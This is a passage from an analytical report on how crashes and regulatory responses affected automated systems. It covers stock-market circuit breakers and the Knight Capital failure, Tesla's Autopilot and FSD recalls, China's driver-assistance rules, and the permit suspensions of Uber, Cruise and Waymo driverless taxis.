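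The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow and it fell a little over 9%. In June 2010, regulators and exchanges added pauses for individual stocks, which the SEC's chair presented to Congress as a way to help prevent a recurrence. In 2013 they lowered the market-wide thresholds to their present levels, and that April they began replacing the pauses for individual stocks with *limit up-limit down* bands. For large companies' shares, the band usually extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it is wider for smaller companies. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band. If the best available price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

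The SEC also adopted the *market access rule* in November 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, broke that rule within two years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them out. A technician had missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.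 In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and had never retested Power Peg afterward.

On 1 August the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for each of them. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, and it lost more than $460 million.

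Knight's staff could have caught the fault before the market opened, when the system sent 97 emails about an error in the router, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The router kept running while technicians searched for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Human monitoring gave little protection without an automatic stop or clear instructions to disconnect the system.

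Knight had a smaller failure the previous October, when staff left test data in a live system and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way, a pattern the SEC criticised. The 2013 case was the first enforcement of the market access rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, and it cost Knight $12 million, less than a thirtieth of the trading loss. Outside investors had rescued the firm with $400 million within a week of the accident, and in July 2013 it merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm at least as committed to automation.

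### Rules that came later

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading venues to test their systems, plan for outages and report serious failures. It does not cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, tried to go further with its proposed *Regulation AT* of 2015. The rule would have required automated traders to have risk controls and a switch to cancel all their orders. It would also have required many trading firms to register and given the agency access to their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to the source code provision because the code is their main asset. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020 in favour of general principles for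 exchanges, which put almost no restrictions on what the programs could do.

China restricted trading much more severely after its stock market crashed in the summer of 2015. From September, a trader who opened more than ten index futures contracts of one type in a day risked being treated as an abnormal trader, speculators had to put down 40% of a contract's value, and fees for same-day trading rose steeply. Volume fell by about 99% from its peak. The authorities relaxed the limits in steps from February 2017, but trading stayed far below the 2015 peak for years. Measuring from that peak exaggerates the fall because it came during a speculative bubble, but any plausible baseline would still show a fall. These limits are this section's clearest case of a restriction causing a lasting retreat. They worked by making ordinary trading uneconomic for both people and programs.

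### What happened to automation's share

The NYSE didn't publish program-trading data until August 1988, so no official series covers the months before the 1987 crash. In the earliest figures, program trading and dividend capture (buying shares briefly to collect a dividend) together fell from 20.7% of activity in 1988 to 10.1% in January 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge in NYSE Volume Points to the Return of Small Investor*. Program trading alone was 8.1% that January. The trade group behind the figures was reluctant to call this a trend. The drop also came more than a year after the crash, when markets were much calmer and gaps between futures and share prices were probably rarer.

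After that, the share rose to 31.4% in a week of August 2001 (Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 31.4 Percent of NYSE Volume*) and to 56.7% in early November 2005 (the blog Crossing Wall Street's *Program Trading Accounts For 56.7% of NYSE Volume*). The two sources may count trades differently from the 1989 figures, but even twice the 1989 share would be less than a third of the 2005 share. By December 2008 the share had fallen to 40.6%, in a week when futures and options expired (Global Custodian's *NYSE Introduces Weekly Program-Trading Data*). No trading-program accident explains that decline, which came during a banking crisis.

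Index arbitrage, which the NYSE had curbed, by contrast fell as a share of volume. The Brady commission's figures imply that arbitrageurs' sales were normally about 8.5% of NYSE volume before the crash. Multiplying the later reports' figures gives about 2% in 2001 and 4% in 2005. Even the highest week, apparently in September 2004 and reported in Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 54.8 Percent of NYSE Volume*, gives only about 6%. The curbs may have contributed to the decline, but they applied only on volatile days. Competition is a likelier cause, because price gaps became smaller and closed sooner as more firms watched for them.

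Calmer markets and thinner margins also explain most of the decline in high-frequency trading after 2010. Industry estimates put it at about 61% of US share trading in 2009 and about 51% in 2012, but its share peaked before the 2010 flash crash. Between 2009 and 2012, estimated annual profits from the activity fell from about $4.9 billion to about $1.25 billion, as trading volume shrank and rival firms spent heavily on faster connections. The VIX, an index of expected volatility, averaged about 31 in 2009 and 18 in 2012. High-frequency traders earn more when prices move a lot, so they would have cut back even if there had been no crash. Later estimates have mostly stayed at around half of US share trading.

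Knight's failure in August 2012 came in the middle of that decline, so its effect is harder to test. The trend shows no obvious break that month, and competitors could take over the firm's share of trading within days. Across trading as a whole, the three incidents caused at most a pause in automation that was too short to see in the data.

### Whether automatic halts work

One explanation for this record is that regulators and investors tolerated faster trading programs because they knew automatic halts would stop trading in a crash. The rules partly fit this explanation. None of the US rules required a person to approve each order, a requirement that would have ended high-frequency trading. Instead, they added more automation through price bands, order checks and halts that work faster than people can.

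Two comparisons weaken the argument that trading halts allowed automation to keep spreading. Currency trading also became heavily automated, although most of it has no market-wide halts. US futures trading kept automating regardless of Regulation AT, though futures exchanges had their own halts. Halts may have calmed politicians after a crash, but automation was cheaper and faster and would probably have spread anyway.

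Whether trading halts work depends partly on their purpose. The best evidence in their favour is the five-second pause of 2010. The E-mini market had run out of buy orders, which distorted prices, and the pause gave other traders time to place orders. Prices stopped falling when trading resumed, though one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Longer halts, which are meant to give frightened investors time to think, have a weaker record. Jacobs pointed out that investors had a whole weekend to think before 19 October 1987, and then sold. Halts can also cause selling if traders rush to get out before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. On 27 October 1997 the Dow hit its 350-point limit and trading stopped for half an hour. Within about 25 minutes of reopening, the index had fallen another 200 points and the market closed for the day. China introduced a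 circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%, so close together that the first halt prompted investors to sell before the second. It shut the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended it that week.

Pauses in single stocks have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 the US bands caused more than 1,200 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders couldn't easily price a fund when some of the shares in it weren't trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

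The current market-wide circuit breakers had their first real test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th as the pandemic spread, triggering a 15-minute halt each time. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, by as much as five percentage points on the 16th. The halts didn't stop the decline, but investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and no halt could have changed that. Trading reopened each time without the breakdown of 1987. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no sign of a magnet effect, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. The SEC made the breakers permanent in 2022.

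## Driver assistance and recalls by software update

When a driver-assistance system fails, US regulators usually leave it running and have the manufacturer change its software, whereas a trading halt stops every program in a market at once. Tesla's Autopilot is the longest-running and best-documented example. A driver using it died in Florida in 2016, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over the system. By late 2026, more drivers than ever were paying for a Tesla system that does much more than Autopilot.

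### What the driver still has to do

With *driver assistance*, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns at junctions and follows a route to a destination. Despite its name, FSD is also a Level 2 system, and the driver is legally responsible for what the car does.

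Officially, neither system has any autonomy, because a person is supposed to supervise it at every moment. In practice, autonomy depends on how long the driver can stop paying attention before the car reacts. For years Teslas checked the driver's attention mainly by measuring small turning forces from the driver's hands on the wheel. Newer ones also use a camera in the cabin. If the car detects no response, it shows a message, then sounds an alarm, then slows down and switches the system off. Stricter checks reduce autonomy even if the car's driving ability stays the same.

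### How the recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces US vehicle safety law, doesn't approve cars before companies sell them. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency looks for defects afterwards in owners' complaints and crash reports. A case usually goes like this:

1. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer questions.
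2. If the evidence points to a defect, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, with tests and a closer study of the crashes.
3. The office then closes the case or presses for a recall. Manufacturers nearly always agree, since NHTSA can order a recall and defend the order in court.
4. Within five working days of deciding that a defect exists, the manufacturer files a report on the defect, the cars that have it and the remedy. It must also notify owners, provide the remedy for free and report its progress every quarter.

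When the remedy is a software update, the cars download it without a garage visit. Waymo uses the same procedure for its driverless taxis. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the update first, but it can open a *recall query* later to check whether the remedy worked.

Recalls by software update can reach almost every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) covers the Autopilot recall of 2,031,220 cars. About 94% of them had the update by mid-2024, and 98.6% had it a year later. By contrast, recalls that require a garage visit typically leave a large minority of cars unrepaired.

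### From the Florida crash to the recalls of 2023

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The system hadn't distinguished the truck's white side from the sky, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue rules. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as one of the causes and found that monitoring the steering wheel had not kept the driver engaged.

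The NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads they weren't designed for. NHTSA, which could have forced changes, had already closed its own case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reported that the crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added Autosteer. A consultancy, Quality Control Systems, later obtained NHTSA's data and found complete mileage records for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars in the data. In those cars, the crash rate had risen by 59%.

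Tesla tightened Autopilot on its own initiative. From September 2016, a driver who repeatedly ignored warnings had to park before using Autosteer again. But the company's most serious failure so far hardly affected its plans, and in October 2016 it began selling FSD as an option, years before the software could drive on city streets.

FSD's first recalls changed how the cars drove. In early 2022 Tesla removed a feature that let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through some stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without stopping fully at a stop sign, or respond too slowly to a new speed limit. Tesla stopped giving FSD to new users until the update was ready, and resumed within weeks. This pause probably delayed FSD's spread by about as long as it lasted.

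The Autopilot case took much longer. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for reasons such as missing data or the other driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators linked drivers' misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. They concluded that the system led drivers to trust it more than its weak attention checks justified.

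Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It checked attention more strictly just after Autopilot came on, and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who kept ignoring warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it clearer when Autosteer had switched off. The update did not add the restriction that the NTSB had wanted since 2017, so drivers could still turn on Autopilot away from highways.

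### Whether the update made drivers safer

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. The same day, it opened a recall query because cars with the update had already crashed (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA sorted 20 such crashes into the same three types as before.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update |
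|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix is almost identical, although 20 crashes are too few to rule out a moderate change. The table also can't show whether crashes became rarer, because that depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. The agency doesn't appear to have published those figures or any result of the query.

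In the agency's own tests with the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The clearer Autosteer setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had already adjusted the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation. A company that sends a remedy over the internet, as Tesla did to two million cars, can weaken it later just as easily.

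No published study seems to have compared the same drivers before and after the recall, but research on earlier attention checks gives some idea of what to expect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used Autopilot. Over about four weeks, they drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. During about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Warnings escalated less often as the weeks passed because the drivers learned to satisfy the system with a quick response. They also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings.

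The sample was small, the drivers knew they were taking part in a study, and the cars ran older software that relied on the wheel sensor. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to satisfy than a sensor that responds to a nudge of the wheel. But even locking drivers out of the system doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. In a 2022 IIHS survey, about 40% of Tesla and Cadillac owners who regularly used driver assistance said the system had at some point locked them out during a drive, yet 42% of the Autopilot users felt comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

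### Use after the recalls

Tesla's counts of paying FSD users include both outright buyers and subscribers. The table lists these counts alongside the main regulatory steps.

| Date | Paying FSD users | Regulatory steps that year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.5 million | Recall over rolling stops; Autopilot case upgraded |
| End of 2023 | 0.6 million | Recalls of FSD in February and Autopilot in December |
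| End of 2024 | 0.8 million | Inquiry into the Autopilot update; first FSD investigation |
| End of 2025 | 1.1 million | Second FSD investigation |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | First FSD investigation upgraded |

Growth was about 20% in 2023, the year of both recalls, and about a third in 2024. 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, a Chinese newspaper article on Tesla's results, that it had reached 67% a year by September 2026. The slow growth in 2023 came before most effects of the Autopilot recall could appear, and the early figures are too heavily rounded to show a small slowdown.

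The distance driven with Tesla's FSD shows no obvious dip after the recall either. The total passed 150 million miles around April 2023 and 300 million in July, so drivers covered as much distance in those three months, after the recall, as in all the time before. The total had passed 10 billion miles by May 2026.

These numbers are for a product that kept improving and that Tesla promoted hard. In spring 2024, a few months after the Autopilot recall, Tesla gave most of its US customers a free month of FSD. In January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer on new cars in North America, so buyers who wanted the car to steer had to pay for FSD. This helps explain why more than 75% of new North American deliveries came with FSD in the third quarter of 2026. FSD, which does more than Autopilot, was replacing it, so counting only Autopilot cars would wrongly suggest a lasting retreat.

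Tesla might still have lost some users because of the recalls. If stricter checks had permanently driven away 10% of its users, then at 67% annual growth Tesla would have reached later totals about two and a half months late, a delay too short to see in annual figures.

### Does it count as a pullback?

The Autopilot recall was a pullback in a narrow sense. If the checks worked as described, drivers had less time to look away, and those who ignored warnings lost the system for a week. A recall carried out by software can also be substantial. An update could have blocked Autopilot on every road outside its intended range and would have reached nearly all the cars within months.

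Critics argue that the recall was too weak to test how a real restriction affects autonomy. Phil Koopman, who studies automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do the least it could get away with. The crash mix and NHTSA's tests support this view. However, such a weak response may not be unusual. Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew few or no formal responses when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, and Tesla crashes are among the typical incidents in their data.

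A forecast should account for what regulators do, including weak measures. The Autopilot case that NHTSA opened in August 2021 took 28 months to lead to a recall, while Tesla updated its software every few weeks. The history is therefore good evidence that this kind of recall doesn't slow adoption. It provides little evidence about the effect of banning the system in places where it often fails.

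Tesla later relaxed its supervision of drivers using FSD. In 2024 it stopped requiring regular pressure on the wheel when the cabin camera showed that the driver was watching the road. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although nearly all US states prohibit texting while driving. Two years after the Autopilot recall, drivers therefore had more freedom to leave the driving to the car than they had before it.

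### Where Tesla stands in late 2026

NHTSA's most advanced case against FSD concerns glare, fog and dust. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to cover 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It involves nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla in July, investigators wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system was struggling or that they had to step in. The NTSB had found something similar about the driver in Florida ten years earlier.

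In October 2025 the agency opened a case on cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of Tesla's disputes, counts about 80 reports, up from 58 at the start, and says the case was still at the preliminary stage in September 2026. Some of the cars had stopped completely at a red light and then set off again. Driver supervision is a poor safeguard against this because drivers have little reason to expect a waiting car to move.

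Some cases go in Tesla's favor. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of sudden braking in 695,000 cars because it had found little danger (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) draws on federal records that withhold many details, and a system that was on didn't necessarily cause the crash. The NTSB found that a driver who hit a house in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

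In December 2025 a California administrative judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) to be false and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and labelled FSD as supervised, but the cars could do as much as before. The state dropped the suspension in February 2026.

Regulators outside North America have been extending permission for supervised FSD. In Europe, where a system needs approval before drivers can use it, nine EU countries allowed it by October 2026, including four added since the end of June. Tesla has also started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA has opened an examination of how the company certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla has promised that private cars will have unsupervised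 FSD in 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). The company has missed many such dates, so the promise is better evidence of its intentions than of when it will deliver.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

China responded faster and more broadly to a single crash. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 saloon was travelling at about 116 km/h with driver assistance on, on a motorway in Anhui province. As it approached a section closed for roadworks, it warned the driver, who took over. About two seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died.

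On 16 April the industry ministry called in about 60 manufacturers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, stop using customers to test unfinished software, and update less often. Significant updates needed official clearance. The crash made these rules more urgent, but the ministry and the market regulator had already issued a notice on tighter control of updates in February, a month before the crash.

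In September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s with a software update because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise or handle extreme situations. The ministry also published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in January 2027. It would require driving tests of the systems and stricter monitoring of drivers. Unlike NHTSA's case against Tesla, the standard would apply to the whole industry and to cars that hadn't yet crashed.

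Adoption of Level 2 assistance in China kept rising, from about 57% of new passenger cars in 2024 to about 63% in the first seven months of 2025, according to the ministry. Sales of such cars in those seven months were 21% higher than a year earlier. Even Xiaomi recovered quickly, taking about 289,000 orders for its next model within an hour in June 2025. The adoption figures count cars sold with the equipment, so they would not reflect owners who became nervous and stopped using it.

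In December 2025, less than nine months after the crash, the ministry also approved China's first two Level 3 models. Changan's could drive itself at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing, and the one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. The approvals came from a pilot programme that began in 2023, so the crash didn't cancel existing plans, though it may have slowed them. The government restricted how companies sold, tested and updated their driver-assistance systems, but let drivers keep using them.

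Tesla has waited longer for approval in China than its local rivals. In September 2026, Tesla employees in China were still testing the version of FSD that drives on city streets, and in October Musk said the company was seeking broader approval. The Xiaomi crash may have made officials more cautious, but Tesla also had to satisfy Chinese rules on storing road data inside the country, and it had begun seeking approval well before the crash.

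## Driverless taxis and suspended permits

When NHTSA presses for a recall of driver-assistance software, drivers keep using it while the manufacturer sends out a fix. But a state that issues permits for driverless taxis can take the taxis off the road the same day. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each lost permission to drive in some places after an incident. Uber later sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave a record number of rides in California in September 2026.

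### How regulators narrow a permit

In California, the DMV decides where driverless cars may drive and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). A company applying to the DMV must state its cars' *operational design domain*, the conditions they are designed for, such as particular areas, roads, speeds and weather. It needs the DMV's approval again before it enters a new area, and cities have no veto.

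The California DMV issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means serving the public. A regulator can therefore move a company back a stage without ending its work. It can also leave the permit in place but limit what it covers. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can close an area for the length of an emergency, and companies must order their cars out within two minutes.

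### Uber after the death in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions after each change, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving and, to avoid false alarms, had programmed that software to wait one second before braking hard. The safety driver, the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on a phone.

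Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its cities. Eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation. It resumed road testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, with two employees in each car, on a short loop between two of its offices. The cars drove no faster than 25 mph and stayed off the road at night and in the rain. California gave Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, just before the pandemic. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invest $400 million in the company.

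Uber's retreat was lasting, but the crash was probably only part of the cause. The unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut Uber's income from rides. Lyft, Uber's main US competitor, sold its own self-driving unit four months later without a comparable crash. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022, also without one. The crash halted Uber's testing for nine months, badly damaged its reputation, and made an expensive side business harder to defend.

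Uber's customers can still hail driverless cars. In Austin and Atlanta they book Waymo's cars through the Uber app.

### Cruise and the withheld information

Cruise got further than Uber, receiving approval for paid driverless rides on 2 June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In August 2023 the commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed.

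On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software wrongly registered a side collision and followed its procedure for one by pulling over. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise briefed the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended at the first stop, and the agency learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, had internet trouble, and never mentioned the dragging aloud.

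On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Two days later it stopped running its driverless cars in every state, although California's order didn't require that. It then recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. The fines that followed totaled about $2 million, far less than the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016.

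In 2024 Cruise returned to Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with human drivers, but it never got its driverless permits back. On 10 December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had helped create that competition. Waymo went from roughly 10,000 paid rides a week in the summer of 2023 to more than 150,000 by the end of 2024, while Cruise gave almost none.

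The hidden information probably mattered more than the dragging. Within weeks, Cruise released a software update that corrected its rule for pulling over, but it had no comparably quick way to convince a regulator that its future reports would be complete.

### Displacement from Cruise to Waymo

Driverless taxis in California carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million miles a month by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Waymo accounted for all of that growth, since Cruise had gone. If Cruise had provided half of the state's rides in 2023 and none of its passengers had switched to Waymo, the formula for a level loss would give a delay of one doubling time, which was then about four months for Waymo's rides in California.

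Competitors were slower to replace Cruise in other cities. Cruise had been running driverless taxis in Austin since late 2022, but Waymo didn't open its public service there until March 2025. Houston went even longer without a replacement. A competitor can take over a stopped firm's passengers only if it has spare cars and permission to operate in the same city.

Testing recovered more slowly than rides. Companies drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2023, 4.5 million in the following year, and more than 9 million in the year to November 2025. Cruise's exit explains only part of the fall, because Waymo had moved much of its driving from testing to paid service, which doesn't count as testing. A California Assembly committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and only Waymo with a permit to deploy fully driverless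 cars.

If the next incident forced Waymo to stop operating in California, its passengers would mostly go back to human drivers rather than switch to another driverless service. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* points out that other driverless operators in the state, such as Zoox and Nuro, hold pilot permits that bar them from charging fares.

### Waymo's first year on freeways

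Waymo was the first company to sell driverless rides on US freeways, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The service ran for about six months before its first halt.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Waymo opens freeways to passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later adds Miami and Austin |
| 18 May 2026 | Waymo cars drive into freeway construction zones in California |
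| 21 May | Waymo confirms that it has halted freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars |
| 29–30 July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |

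In May Waymo said that it expected to resume freeway routes "soon", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but resuming took ten weeks. Potter notes that the June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reproduces one passenger's account of a car that went through cones and swerved around trucks with police sirens behind it. According to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the software update improved how the cars recognised a work zone and chose a route around it.

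The first pullback ended before Waymo had solved the problem that caused it. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the November incursions came after the restrictions and corrective steps that followed the events of 18 May. The second pullback came 15 weeks after the return and is stricter. The order covers Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't test a fix on California's freeways without a person in the car.

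Waymo extended the halt to its other freeway markets, as Cruise had extended its 2023 halt to its whole service. Only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Before lifting the order, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of early December 2026, the DMV had not announced an end to the order.

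Waymo's case is very different from Cruise's. The DMV has not accused Waymo of hiding anything, and it barred the company's taxis from only one type of road. They still run on city streets, where they give most of their rides.

Floods also led Waymo to pull back. In May 2026 it recalled 3,800 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads, and it suspended service in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). By September it had more than 200 cars in commercial service in Atlanta.

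### Expansion during the halts

While Waymo was losing and regaining access to freeways, regulators were allowing it into new areas. In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo to operate in much more of Northern and Southern California, and on 14 August 2026 the utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides there. The new markets include Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

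An earlier incident may still have delayed the August approval. The commission's staff took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion in 2024 and eight weeks in 2025, but 28 weeks in 2026. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco during which stalled Waymos blocked streets. Staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review, but on 1 May they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during such disruptions and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. The expansion request was also much bigger than the earlier ones, so the incident can't explain all of the extra 20 weeks. Waymo also caused part of the delay by filing ten weeks after the DMV's approval, compared with about one week in 2024 and 2025.

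A slow review like this one would not appear on a list of suspensions, but it mattered because the same application covered the Ojai, a new vehicle that costs Waymo less than the modified Jaguars it had relied on. Within a week of the approval, ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reported that riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles could get an Ojai and that about 300 were in service.

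### Why growth slowed

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Weekly rides doubled every 4.7 months on average over the first 11 months, then took another 11 months to double again.

In October 2026 Waymo was probably somewhat more than halfway to its target of one million rides a week by the end of the year, though press reports still put it at about half. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. About 58% of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to a list of fleets that *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) took from Bloomberg. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 600,000 rides a week. That is well below the four million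 a month in Herger's headline, which would mean more than 900,000 a week.

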